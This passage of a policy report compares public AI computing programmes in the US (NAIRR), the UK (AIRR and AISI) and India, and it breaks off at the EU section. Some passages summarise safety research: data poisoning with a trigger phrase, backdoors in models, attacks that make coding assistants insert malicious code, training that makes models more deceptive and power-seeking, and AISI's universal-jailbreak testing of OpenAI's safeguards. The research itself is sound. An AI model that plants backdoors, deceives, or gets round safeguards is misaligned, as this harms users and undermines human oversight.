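A team new to large machines can ask for a *start-up* allocation, which gives it a capped amount of time on one resource for up to three months. The application is an online form with an optional one-page document, and reviewers answer within two weeks. The team can use the allocation to measure how long its code takes to run, which it needs to know for a full request.

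A full research request is a proposal of up to three pages. At least two reviewers judge it, in batches that start around the middle of each month. Dahan (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, lists six criteria:

- fit with the programme's focus areas
- readiness to start and make progress soon
- technical feasibility
- need for NAIRR's resources
- the team's relevant experience
- a justified estimate of the hours required

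The estimate is a common reason for rejection. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, show applicants a good example, from a team that plans 200 training runs. The team knows from earlier work that one run takes about 500 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip that is roughly half as fast as an H100. It wants to do half the runs on such chips, so it asks for

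100 × 500 = 50,000 processor-hours.

For the other half it requests 25,000 hours on a different type of processor in San Diego.

In a weaker example, the team requests 18,000 hours on machines with four chips each, or 72,000 processor-hours. The team cites past experiments that took 1,000 to 2,000 processor-hours but never shows how many of them the new project requires, so reviewers can't tell whether it needs the time or guessed. Reviewers may not check every sum, though. In another example, which Michael and Middelkoop label "excellent", the team budgets $1,335 a month for an OpenAI model, but the quantities and prices it lists come to $1,375.

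A committee then matches the approved projects to machines. Every organisation that supplies resources has a representative on it. The committee can change the machine or the number of hours. Applicants hear the result within three months and get access to the machine one to three weeks later.

When the pilot was new, in January 2024, reviewers considered proposals and answered every two weeks, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2024). Decisions slowed to once a month under the call that opened that May, according to *NAIRR Program*, a page by ALCF, an Energy Department computing centre.

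Researchers must use their hours within 12 months and report on their progress. A team that needs more time applies for a supplement through a similar process or submits a new proposal. An evaluator with only two weeks to test an unreleased model would need to have an allocation already.

### What companies give and what they can influence

NSF lists what each outside partner pledged to the pilot. Some of the largest gifts, and some that came with conditions, are below. NSF separately announced the contribution from Voltage Park, a cloud provider.

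| Donor | Gift | Terms or status |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of cloud computing | Cloud service on pause |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits | Includes access to OpenAI models |
| Voltage Park | One million H100-hours | Includes expert support |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud credits for at least 20 projects | On pause |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model credits | Research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts |
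| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers | Climate-related projects |

A cloud credit is a sum of money that the recipient can spend only with the donor. If the donor raises its prices, the credit buys fewer hours. Voltage Park avoided this problem by promising a number of hours. Its gift of one million hours will still run out, and is what 114 chips supply in a year of constant use. A publicly owned machine costs more at the start and becomes outdated, but a university can keep allocating time on it for years without asking a company for another donation.

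Researchers who access Claude or an OpenAI model over the internet send it text and receive its output. They can test how the model behaves, but they can't examine or change the calculations inside it. The company can also replace the model before anyone repeats the experiment.

Donors influence the programme by choosing which research their gifts support. Anthropic reserved its contribution for climate projects, while OpenAI supported safety work. Donors can also stop giving. The programme listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause" in September 2025 and again in January 2026. Some companies also offer "deep partnerships", working closely with selected research teams on topics and schedules that vary by company.

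Because donors sit on the matching committee, a company could learn early about a project that tests its products, or discourage the committee from assigning resources to that project. Applicants who request only government-funded machines can ask the programme to hide their proposals from the companies, but a researcher who needs a company's credits to study that company's model cannot. There is no public evidence that a donor has blocked critical research, though an outsider would have trouble detecting it.

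### How much computing there is

The only published total for the pilot's computing power dates from its early days. *The NAIRR Pilot*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, estimated that the pilot's machines were equivalent to about 5,000 H100 chips. AI projects had access to about 3.3 million hours on them. CSET calculated that this was not enough to train GPT-4, but was probably enough to train GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, once.

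That total is now out of date because it included Summit, an Energy Department supercomputer that was not on the list of resources in January 2026. The federally supported machines on that list have about 1,360 H100-class chips in total, plus many older processors. NAIRR users get only part of this capacity because the owners also serve other researchers. The two large systems in Illinois, Delta and DeltaAI, provide the equivalent of 2.6 million A100-hours a year for NAIRR projects, according to Johnson.

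The 200 runs in the good example above would take 100,000 A100-hours, so Delta and DeltaAI could support 26 such projects a year. Many awards are much smaller. A group led by David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on a machine in Texas, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators across the country*.

By April 2025 the pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects, or about 1.7 requests for each approval. Demand may exceed supply by more than this ratio, because the committee can approve a project with fewer hours than the team requested and because researchers with very big projects have little reason to apply.

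The distance from a frontier training run is enormous. The 200 runs in the good example would take about 50,000 hours on H100s. Epoch AI's assumptions about how many H100s OpenAI used to train GPT-4.5, and for how many days, give a range of

40,000 × 90 × 24 ≈ 86 million processor-hours

to

100,000 × 165 × 24 = 396 million processor-hours.

OpenAI's single run therefore used roughly 1,700 to 7,900 times as much computing as the whole academic project. Its chips could have completed all 200 academic runs in 30 to 75 minutes.

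### Safety research on shared machines

The National Deep Inference Fabric, a service based at Northeastern University in Boston, is the clearest example of safety research that needs public computing. It will let researchers study the internal workings of very large AI models, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. It uses NAIRR resources and the DeltaAI system.

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation to produce an answer. Researchers can record the numbers in one layer, change some of them and let the model continue. If the change turns a refusal into a harmful answer, those numbers helped cause the refusal. Such experiments can reveal whether a model represents something internally that it leaves out of its answers, such as the fact that it is being tested.

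This work is difficult on a university department's own computers because the whole model has to be in memory. Antypas describes the Fabric as a way to "probe and alter internals of trillion-parameter AI models". Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. If each of a trillion parameters takes up two bytes, the model needs 2,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, so it takes

2,000 ÷ 80 = 25 chips

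to store the model, before any calculation begins. DeltaAI's 456 chips could hold 18 copies at most, with no room for other work. If many researchers send their experiments to one loaded copy, each of them avoids the cost of setting up another.

The Fabric can expose the internals only of models whose parameters are available to it, which excludes the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. The NSF has mainly described what researchers will be able to do with it, without citing a discovery that depended on it.

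A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR computing to show that an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code while their output still looked normal. In another project, researchers at the University of Washington studied how to remove *backdoors*, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Doctoral students at the University of Utah have used DeltaAI to test whether language models remain reliable and trustworthy after developers compress them to run more cheaply.

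Some of this work might have happened anyway. The NSF's ACCESS programme also allocates time on several of the same machines. The agency says many teams would have found their research difficult or impossible without NAIRR, but it has not compared them with teams whose applications failed.

It is also unclear how much of NAIRR's computing goes to safety, because no one appears to have published the share. The programme publishes the title, abstract and resources of each award, so someone could count the safety projects. Its stated priorities have shifted. When the pilot began, an NSF official said it would first prioritise "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". The call that opened in May 2024 had a separate focus area for AI safety, reliability, security and privacy. By September 2025, safety no longer had its own focus area. The nearest equivalent was interpretability, security and trust,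 which shared a focus area with AI for scientific discovery. Safety projects can still qualify.

### Is it too small to matter?

Critics can easily argue that a few thousand shared chips help universities teach and publish but leave the main safety questions to companies. The early pilot had 5,000 H100-equivalents, one-fortieth of the number of chips in xAI's Colossus in March 2025. On this view, academics who can't train anything close to a frontier model can't independently study how choices made during training create or prevent dangerous behaviour, and they may spend years on methods that work in small models but fail in large ones.

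Most research doesn't require a frontier training run. Examining a finished model takes far less computing than training it, and the coding-assistant study found a weakness without large-scale computing. Small awards also train people. NAIRR has supported 6,000 students, some of whom may later work for the testing agencies and companies that need evaluators.

The reply holds for experiments on open models and for finding flaws that also appear in small models, but not for research on how frontier models acquire their behaviour. NAIRR could support a little of that research if it concentrated its computing hours on a few large projects, though it would then have to turn away many of the small teams it exists to serve. Antypas suggested that researchers might need to form consortia for the largest projects, which would at least let several universities share one large allocation.

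### A programme without its own law

The NSF runs NAIRR under its general powers and pays for it from its general budget. No law requires the agency to continue. In 2026, a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill to establish NAIRR formally, but the programme still lacked permanent status in September, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

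Authorization would make NAIRR harder for a future NSF director to abandon, and universities might be more willing to hire permanent staff to support it. Authorization would not supply any money, however. Under the current arrangement, the NSF can drop unpopular services and add new kinds of chips without asking Congress to amend a law, but researchers depend on an agency whose own budget is in dispute.

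The administration's request for fiscal year 2027 would cut the NSF's budget by 55%, while the House's version of the spending bill would cut it by roughly 20%, to about $7 billion. If the NSF office that pays for research computing were cut by the same percentage from its 2025 level of $249 million, it would have about $112 million under the administration's plan and $199 million under the House's.

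The effect on NAIRR could be smaller. The administration has made AI for science a priority, and its research memorandum for fiscal year 2028 calls for more access to advanced computing. The operations centre costs less than 0.2% of even the reduced NSF budget, so the agency could easily protect it, but new machines cost much more. Free computing time is also of little use to professors who have lost the grants that paid their students to run experiments. GovExec reported that the NSF had already terminated many grants since April 2025, including some for research on detecting deepfakes.

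Congress had not settled the NSF's budget by 30 November 2026. The stopgap law gives the agency about $1.7 billion for the period to 11 December, compared with the $0.8 billion it would get under the administration's request. Proposals for the regional hubs were due on 4 November, so the NSF has begun the selection without knowing whether its budget for the year will be closer to $4 billion or $9 billion.

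## The United Kingdom's research supercomputers and its AI Security Institute

The British counterpart to NAIRR is the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which gives researchers, public bodies and smaller companies free time on supercomputers. The British government paid for new machines designed for AI, whereas NAIRR relies on existing ones. It promised part of the new machines' time to the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funds both AIRR and AISI, so one department decides how to divide public computing between safety testing and the needs of science and start-ups.

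### Two machines and a long queue

The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes two machines. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia processors, each containing an H100-class chip. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel processors. The government expects to have spent about £350 million on the two machines by 2030. Computer Weekly reports that £225 million of the £300 million first phase went to Isambard-AI.

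If Isambard-AI's processors are in use 90% of the time, like those of the invented machine in the first section, it supplies

5,448 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 43 million processor-hours a year.

Dawn adds about 8 million hours on a less widely used chip. Isambard-AI's grant covers the purchase and five years of running costs. If £225 million is the whole grant, an hour on one of Isambard-AI's processors costs the public about £1.05.

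Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, told TechInformed that Isambard-AI could train a latest-generation model in "a few weeks". That can be true only of fairly small models. Running every processor for four weeks provides about 3.7 million processor-hours. Epoch AI's lower estimate for GPT-4.5 implies 86 million, which would take the entire machine about two years.

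Isambard-AI opened later than planned. The grant terms, set out in the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard AI Project Description*, called for the full machine to be running by the end of September 2024 and for research to start that December. The first 168 processors went into service in 2024, but researchers did not get access to the other 5,280 until August 2025. This was still quick for a public supercomputer, which usually takes three to five years to go from funding to operation, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*.

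Demand then grew quickly. In early 2025 almost 60 projects shared about 100,000 hours on Isambard-AI's small first phase, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*. By the middle of 2026 the machine had close to 4,000 users. "It's actually full all the time now," McIntosh-Smith said on the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's podcast *Node to Node*, adding that every call for proposals drew requests for far more time than the centre had.

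DSIT controls the allocation of Isambard-AI, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, runs most of the calls. The main routes in 2026 come from the government's AIRR guidance, the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* and the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*:

| Route | Who it is for | Processor-hours per project | Time limit |
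|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and teams testing code | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Larger teams from universities or industry | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months |
| AI Open Access | Projects in the government's science priority areas | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |
| Sovereign AI | Start-ups that the government backs | Up to 1 million | Set with each company |
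| AISI | AISI's own work | No published amount | Continuing |

Successful applicants get hours but no cash. Companies can also bid to buy time at commercial rates if DSIT approves, ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* reported.

The largest award, 1.4 million hours over a year, equals about 178 processors running at the same 90% rate. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) favours awards of this size. Two of its allocation principles are "big bets over small wins" and "inclusivity, but not equality", meaning anyone may apply but the department will not spread the hours thinly. A third principle lets the government redirect capacity in an emergency, such as a public health threat.

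### AISI's share of the machines

Safety research was one of the original reasons for building Isambard-AI. Its grant terms commit it to supporting research on "frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety", and list the Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's forerunner, among the intended users. AISI's founding paper, quoted in Alam (2024), said that running evaluations would depend on access to compute and mentioned the new machine in Bristol. A diagram of the system from STFC (2024), a public research council, listed AISI separately from the schemes through which researchers apply for access.

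The Roadmap made this a guarantee in July 2025. AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, each get a dedicated track and decide for themselves how to use it. AISI therefore doesn't have to compete with university proposals or wait for a call to open, which matters when a developer offers it a model for only a short time.

Isambard-AI's total capacity is public, but DSIT did not say what share of it AISI's track would receive. DSIT could give AISI 1% or 20% and still keep its promise. OpenAI, by contrast, had promised its safety team a percentage of an unclear total.

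The government also does not appear to have published how many hours of supercomputer time AISI has used. Officials should be able to find out easily, because Alam (2025), a presentation by the Bristol centre's chief technology officer, describes a dashboard that reports each project's use to the people who allocate time. A member of Parliament could ask for AISI's total in a written question. The answer to one such question in April 2026 gave the number of processors in each machine on three dates.

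The UK government's *AI Open Access call* offers up to 8 million hours on Isambard-AI, UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* for AI in science offered another 8 million, and the Innovator call offered 2 million across both machines. Even if all 18 million hours were used on Isambard-AI in one year, they would take up 42% of its supply. The University of Bristol keeps about 5%. AISI, the Sovereign AI companies, the small awards and any large projects arranged outside these calls share the rest, but there are no public figures for how much each gets.

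Each one per cent of Isambard-AI that AISI uses under its priority access is about 430,000 hours a year, enough for 43 of the largest Gateway awards or eight of the smallest Open Access projects. In early 2025 few of those projects would have been waiting, but the machine is now full, so any time AISI uses is unavailable to other applicants.

But AISI's priority access may be one of the few ways for safety research to get a large allocation. Open Access favours materials science, nuclear fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI-driven discovery. An independent researcher studying deception in language models would have to present the work as AI-driven discovery and compete with drug discovery projects.

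Two published projects give some idea of how AISI uses its computing hours. In the first, AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, on *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants documents in the text that a model learns from. The researchers had to train models from scratch, with different amounts of poisoned text, to see when the attack worked. It took only a few hundred documents, far fewer than they expected, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. The planted behaviour was harmless (the models produced gibberish in response to a trigger phrase), so the result doesn't establish that an attacker could plant a dangerous behaviour with so few documents.

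In the second, Geodesic Research trained open models on invented news, fiction and research articles about AI. Models that read about badly behaved AI became more deceptive and more inclined to seek power, while flattering portrayals had the opposite effect. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports that making 0.1% of the training text positive was enough for a strong effect, and OpenAI has since used Geodesic's texts in its own experiments. The university's anniversary article attributes the project to AISI, so AISI may have passed some of its computing hours to an outside group.

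Both projects are research on how training shapes behaviour, which AISI can do without a developer's permission. Isambard-AI is much less useful for testing a closed model before release, because the developer controls the model and the servers that run it.

### The cancelled machine in Edinburgh

The AIRR was originally part of a larger plan. In 2023 the Conservative government backed a £900 million investment in British computing, according to the IET's *One of Europe's fastest supercomputers to be built in Bristol*. The government also planned an *exascale* computer at the University of Edinburgh, able to perform a billion billion calculations a second.

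In August 2024, weeks after taking office, the Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of these commitments. It dropped £800 million for the Edinburgh machine and £500 million for further expansion of the AIRR, saying its predecessor had announced the projects without funding them. Isambard-AI and Dawn, which were already under way, went ahead.

Isambard-AI could not simply take over Edinburgh's work, because climate models and fluid simulations need precise arithmetic, usually with 64 binary digits (bits) per number, while AI training can use numbers with only eight. *Isambard-AI* (2024), a paper on the machine's design, gives its speed as more than 21 exaflops (billion billion operations a second) on 8-bit numbers but only about 0.25 exaflops on 64-bit ones. The cancellation left AI researchers with the machines they had been promised but without the next expansion, while scientists who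 run simulations lost the replacement for an ageing national computer.

The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 restored the ambition for AI computing, calling for at least 20 times as much AIRR capacity by 2030, but it did not restore the Edinburgh project. *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan*, by the technology trade body techUK, objected that the plan never mentioned the exascale programme and did not seem to rest on a good understanding of the country's computing needs outside AI.

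Ministers reversed the Edinburgh decision in the Spending Review of June 2025 and committed up to £750 million to a new national supercomputer there. They expect it to open in 2027 and to handle both simulations and AI. The Roadmap warned that most of Britain's public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months, by about the end of 2026. Edinburgh could have been building the replacement during the ten months between cancellation and reinstatement.

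The Roadmap also plans to use more than £1 billion to expand the AIRR's capacity from 21 to 420 exaflops of AI computing by 2030. A capacity of 420 exaflops is equivalent to about 109,000 of Isambard-AI's processors. xAI's Colossus had nearly twice that many chips in March 2025. A 20-fold increase in five years is growth of about 1.8 times a year, slightly below the rate that Pilz and colleagues measured for leading public machines and far below the rate for private ones. Even if DSIT delivers the whole plan on time, British public computing will probably fall further behind that of the largest companies.

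Little of the new capacity had arrived by spring 2026. That April, a junior minister at DSIT reported in a written answer that both machines still had the processors they launched with (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Some UKRI calls have since offered time on a machine called Zenith instead of Dawn. Emma Hindley, the DSIT official responsible for the AIRR, said in mid-2026 that the government was working on a cloud service and would build another large supercomputer "in the next few years".

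The money is also arriving late in the period, as DSIT expects annual AIRR investment to pass £300 million only in 2029. For the financial year that began in April 2026, DSIT (2026) asked Parliament for £150.3 million more for the unit that includes the AIRR, but that increase also pays for the government's stakes in AI start-ups. British departments have an advantage over the NSF because the Spending Review set their capital budgets up to 2029–30, whereas American agencies wait for Congress every year. Ministers can still withdraw support from a multi-year plan, as they did with Edinburgh's supercomputer in 2024.

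### AISI's staff and money

AISI began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) said AISI had grown to more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 of the most advanced models.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) funding in 2026 was almost six times that of its American counterpart, CAISI, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The article puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million, so AISI's must be a little under $90 million a year.

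AISI's budget is harder to follow from one year to the next. Parliament votes on totals for broad headings of DSIT's spending, and the heading that covers AI also covers broadband, the media regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator. The totals have no separate lines for AISI or broadband. The heading's day-to-day budget rose from £88 million to £148 million in 2026–27, but DSIT attributes much of the increase to digital skills training and cyber resilience, so the rise is a poor guide to AISI's funding.

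Outsiders also cannot easily tell how AISI splits its money between testing and its own research. AISI is more open about grants, and reports more than £15 million in funding for outside research. Its £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project for work on problems such as AI misuse and protecting critical systems from failure, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

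Testing is likely to need a growing part of the budget. In July 2026 AISI warned that low-budget tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, because a model that fails at a cyberattack may succeed when given more computing power. "The most informative evaluations may be expensive," it wrote (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). An evaluator that spends more on each model must find more money or test fewer models.

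### The Alignment Project

AISI's largest grant programme is the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The project gives outside researchers grants of £50,000 to £1 million to study alignment, the problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had worked on. AISI chooses among proposals with the help of outside experts.

The project also distributes compute. Amazon Web Services offered recipients up to £5 million of it, so they don't have to queue for Isambard-AI. The offer resembles the cloud credits in NAIRR and has the same drawbacks. Other early backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, UKRI, Anthropic and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences.

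In February 2026 the British government announced that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, that the fund had reached £27 million, and that the first grants would go to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Because AISI planned a second round, the first grants must average less than £450,000, the fund's total divided by 60. That amount would employ a few researchers for two or three years.

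The pooled fund gives alignment researchers money without requiring them to work for a developer. A developer that contributes cannot withdraw support from one project whose findings it dislikes, though it could decline to contribute next time. Two of the funders, OpenAI and Anthropic, also make models that AISI tests, which gives AISI a financial reason to stay on good terms with them. There is no public evidence that this has led AISI to soften a test result.

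### Access without a legal power

No British law requires a developer to show AISI an unreleased model, so AISI relies on voluntary agreements, which DSIT's annual report says it has secured with the major frontier developers. In return, developers get free testing by specialists, some of whom have knowledge that the companies lack and cannot easily hire. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on defending computer networks, and with people who have access to secret information about weapons and hostile states.

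AISI also has influence in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ became AISI's interim director, Transformer reported. No law requires developers to give AISI access, but the prime minister's adviser would know if one refused.

AISI chooses what to test and concentrates on the most capable models and on severe risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control. It has tested more than 30 models since 2023, or roughly one a month, so it cannot examine every release in depth. It can also study less of a model if the developer offers it late or only with its safeguards switched on.

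A foreign government could also interrupt AISI's access by forbidding a developer in its country to share a model, even if the developer has an agreement with AISI. Most frontier developers are American, and in 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

### How AISI's findings changed OpenAI's safeguards

In May 2025 AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, first in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software for its user, and later in GPT-5. The testers looked for *universal jailbreaks*, methods that get a model to answer a range of dangerous questions. OpenAI published an account of the work that September.

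OpenAI gave AISI access that customers don't get, including prototype safeguards, model versions trained to refuse nothing, and the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. With this access, the testers could see why an attack had failed and adjust the next one. A real attacker would have to work more slowly, so safeguards that withstand such a test are more likely to withstand attacks by the public.

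AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI said it responded to some with software fixes, to others with stricter enforcement of its rules, and to others by training its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, on the new attacks.

The evidence for these changes comes from OpenAI, which benefits from appearing cooperative. Its account is still good evidence that AISI's findings led to repairs, because a company inventing a flattering story would have little reason to include a dozen vulnerabilities in its own product. It is weaker evidence that the repairs made misuse much harder, since OpenAI did not report how often the attacks succeeded before and after the repairs.

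The practice continued in 2026, when OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found, according to Transformer. AISI therefore has influence at more than one company, although in every case the developer decided what to fix.

### Goodwill and the priority for national security

The most obvious weakness of voluntary testing is that a developer can refuse, and is most likely to do so when a test could delay a valuable product. AISI cannot order a company to postpone a release or repair a fault. It has tested more than 30 models, which suggests that major developers have usually agreed so far, but, at least publicly, none has yet had to choose between cooperating with AISI and avoiding a very large financial loss.

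Voluntary agreements can give deeper access than a law might. OpenAI voluntarily supplied prototypes and versions without safeguards, whereas a law might require companies to hand over only a finished model for two weeks. A company forced to cooperate might also have its lawyers negotiate every request. This is a good argument against replacing the agreements with a narrow legal duty, but not against a law that guarantees minimum access and leaves companies free to offer more. Such a law would matter mainly for developers that refuse to cooperate voluntarily.

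DSIT's other responsibilities raise a question about AISI's independence. The department's Sovereign AI Unit has a partnership with Anthropic, which the Roadmap describes as a way to gain a British "stake" in frontier AI. Ministers who want a company to invest in Britain may be reluctant to embarrass it. AISI can answer that Anthropic's own documentation reports faults AISI found, but the public doesn't know which findings were kept private.

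AISI's focus on security is also contentious. When the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, it said AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Someone unfairly rejected for a job or a loan by an AI system can expect little help from an institute that studies pathogens and cyberattacks, even though such rejections are already possible and a catastrophe may never happen.

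The government replies that other bodies deal with those harms. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, and ministers have acted separately against sexual deepfakes. AISI's expertise in biological weapons and hacking is also much harder to find elsewhere than expertise in discrimination, which universities and regulators have studied for years. Some of its security work protects ordinary users too. In June 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI's largest study of attacks on AI agents had identified tens of thousands of vulnerabilities in areas including healthcare and customer support.

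This division of labour works only if the other bodies can test AI systems themselves. Ofcom and the data protection regulator have legal powers that AISI lacks, but the Roadmap does not give them a dedicated track on Isambard-AI. To run their own large experiments on bias, they would have to apply for time alongside other applicants.

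## Public computing for commercial AI developers in India and the European Union

Britain gives a few start-ups time on a supercomputer that it built mainly for research. India and the European Union run larger programmes for companies that want to build AI models. India rents processors from private suppliers, and in the programme's first year it gave most of them to one company. The EU divides time on publicly owned supercomputers among many small firms, and is now trying to get private consortia to build much bigger sites.

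### Rented processors in India

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore over five years, or about $1.2 billion (a crore is ten million). Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* lists the mission's seven parts, which include computing, datasets, training, finance for start-ups and "Safe & Trusted AI". The computing part aimed to make 10,000 GPUs, the processors most used for AI, available to Indian developers.

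Instead of buying processors, the Indian government invited cloud companies and data centre operators in August 2024 to offer time on theirs at a fixed hourly price. Nineteen submitted proposals, and the IT ministry asked 13 of them to give presentations (MeitY, 2025). Ten reached the price round, according to a government answer in the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2025). They offered 18,693 processors at an average of ₹115.85 an hour, which the government put at 42% below market prices.

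Eligible users get up to 40% off, which would bring the average price down to about ₹69.50 an hour. Prices later fell slightly. siliconindia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push* reports a minister's figures of 34,381 processors from 14 suppliers, at an average subsidised price of ₹65 an hour, less than one US dollar. Start-ups, small businesses, universities and government agencies can apply through a single website.

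Renting was quick because 14,461 of the processors in India's first bidding round were already running when suppliers offered them. Isambard-AI's researchers, by contrast, waited until August 2025 for most of their machine. But those 14,461 processors, more than three-quarters of the round, added nothing to India's stock of chips, and the government will have no machines of its own to keep sharing out when the subsidy ends.

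India's headline totals may also include processors that have not been installed. In May 2025, the Ministry of Electronics & IT announced in *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* that capacity had passed 34,000 processors. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reports that about half that number had been installed. By July 2026, the total on offer was more than 38,000, according to Business Standard.

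### The award to Sarvam AI

In January 2025, ten days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, the ministry asked for proposals to build Indian *foundation models*, general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. It received 67, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*. In April it chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, as the first winner. Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs* reports that Sarvam would get 4,096 H100 GPUs for six months.

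The award comes to about 17.9 million processor-hours, the same as the hypothetical training run in the first section. It is between 5% and 21% of what Epoch AI's assumptions imply for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released two months before the award. It is very large for a public programme, at almost 13 times the largest award open to researchers on Isambard-AI.

The published figures do not show whether the government is covering all of Sarvam's project cost or only 40%. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* gives a project cost of ₹246.71 crore (about $29 million) and a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore (about $12 million), which is 40% of the cost. But the same article cites a person familiar with the scheme, who said that developers of foundation models get a 100% subsidy and only other users get 40%. Either the government agreed to pay the other ₹148 crore separately,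 or Sarvam's recorded subsidy followed the ordinary rule.

On either reading, Sarvam received ₹98.68 crore, or 88% of the ₹111.85 crore in subsidies that the mission had paid out at that point. *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, a press report reposted on a web forum, puts the number of processors allocated to all users at 4,423, which would leave 327 for everyone else. The mission had tens of thousands of processors on its books by then, so the low number probably reflects slow approvals or weak demand more than a shortage of machines.

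In May the ministry added three start-ups, Soket AI Labs, Gnani.ai and Gan.ai, and it went on to approve about 20 proposals in all. But funding stayed concentrated. *From Proposals to Products*, a review by the Indian think tank IMPRI, reports ₹900–988.6 crore for BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, which is up to ten times Sarvam's recorded subsidy.

### What Sarvam built, and what its critics said

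Sarvam originally planned a 70-billion-parameter model that could reason, speak and handle many Indian languages. Construction World's *MeitY Selects Sarvam AI to Build India’s First Sovereign LLM* describes three versions: a large one for difficult tasks, a small one for quick responses, and one compact enough to run on a phone or similar device.

In the first argument, which was about ownership, industry figures including Paras Chopra, the founder of the software company Wingify, publicly objected to the prospect of taxpayers funding a closed model. The head of the mission, Abhishek Singh, then confirmed that models built with government support would be public, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. This condition is substantial because rival start-ups and universities can now build on work they did not win funding for.

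The second argument was about quality. In May 2025 Sarvam released Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model made by further training a model from the French company Mistral. Deedy Das, an investor at the American firm Menlo Ventures, called the launch embarrassing because so few people had downloaded the model in its first two days. Sarvam's defenders answered that young companies rarely succeed at the first attempt and that Indian languages need work that foreign developers have little reason to do. Das's criticism of Sarvam-M was fair, but it was a poor test of the government's choice, because Sarvam had won the award only a month earlier and the award was for a different model.

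In February 2026, Sarvam released the models it had trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The larger one exceeds the size in the original plan, and developers can download it. Sarvam thus delivered roughly what it had promised, about four months after a six-month allocation starting in April would have ended. But parameter counts are a poor guide to quality, and there seems to be no independent study of how many people use the models. NeuronFeed, a news aggregator, reported that Sarvam was close to raising $350 million from investors including Nvidia and Amazon. If so, the award may have helped reduce the company's dependence on public money, though investors could have backed it anyway.

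There was a good technical reason to pick one winner. If the ministry had divided the 4,096 processors equally among the 67 applicants, each would have had 61, or about 270,000 processor-hours over six months. That is plenty to adapt an existing model but far too little to train a large one from scratch. The risk is that officials have to pick the winner from proposals, before anyone has built anything. Executives and researchers who spoke to Business Standard thought cheap computing was an important step but would not close India's gap in AI capability by itself.

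### Shared supercomputers in the European Union

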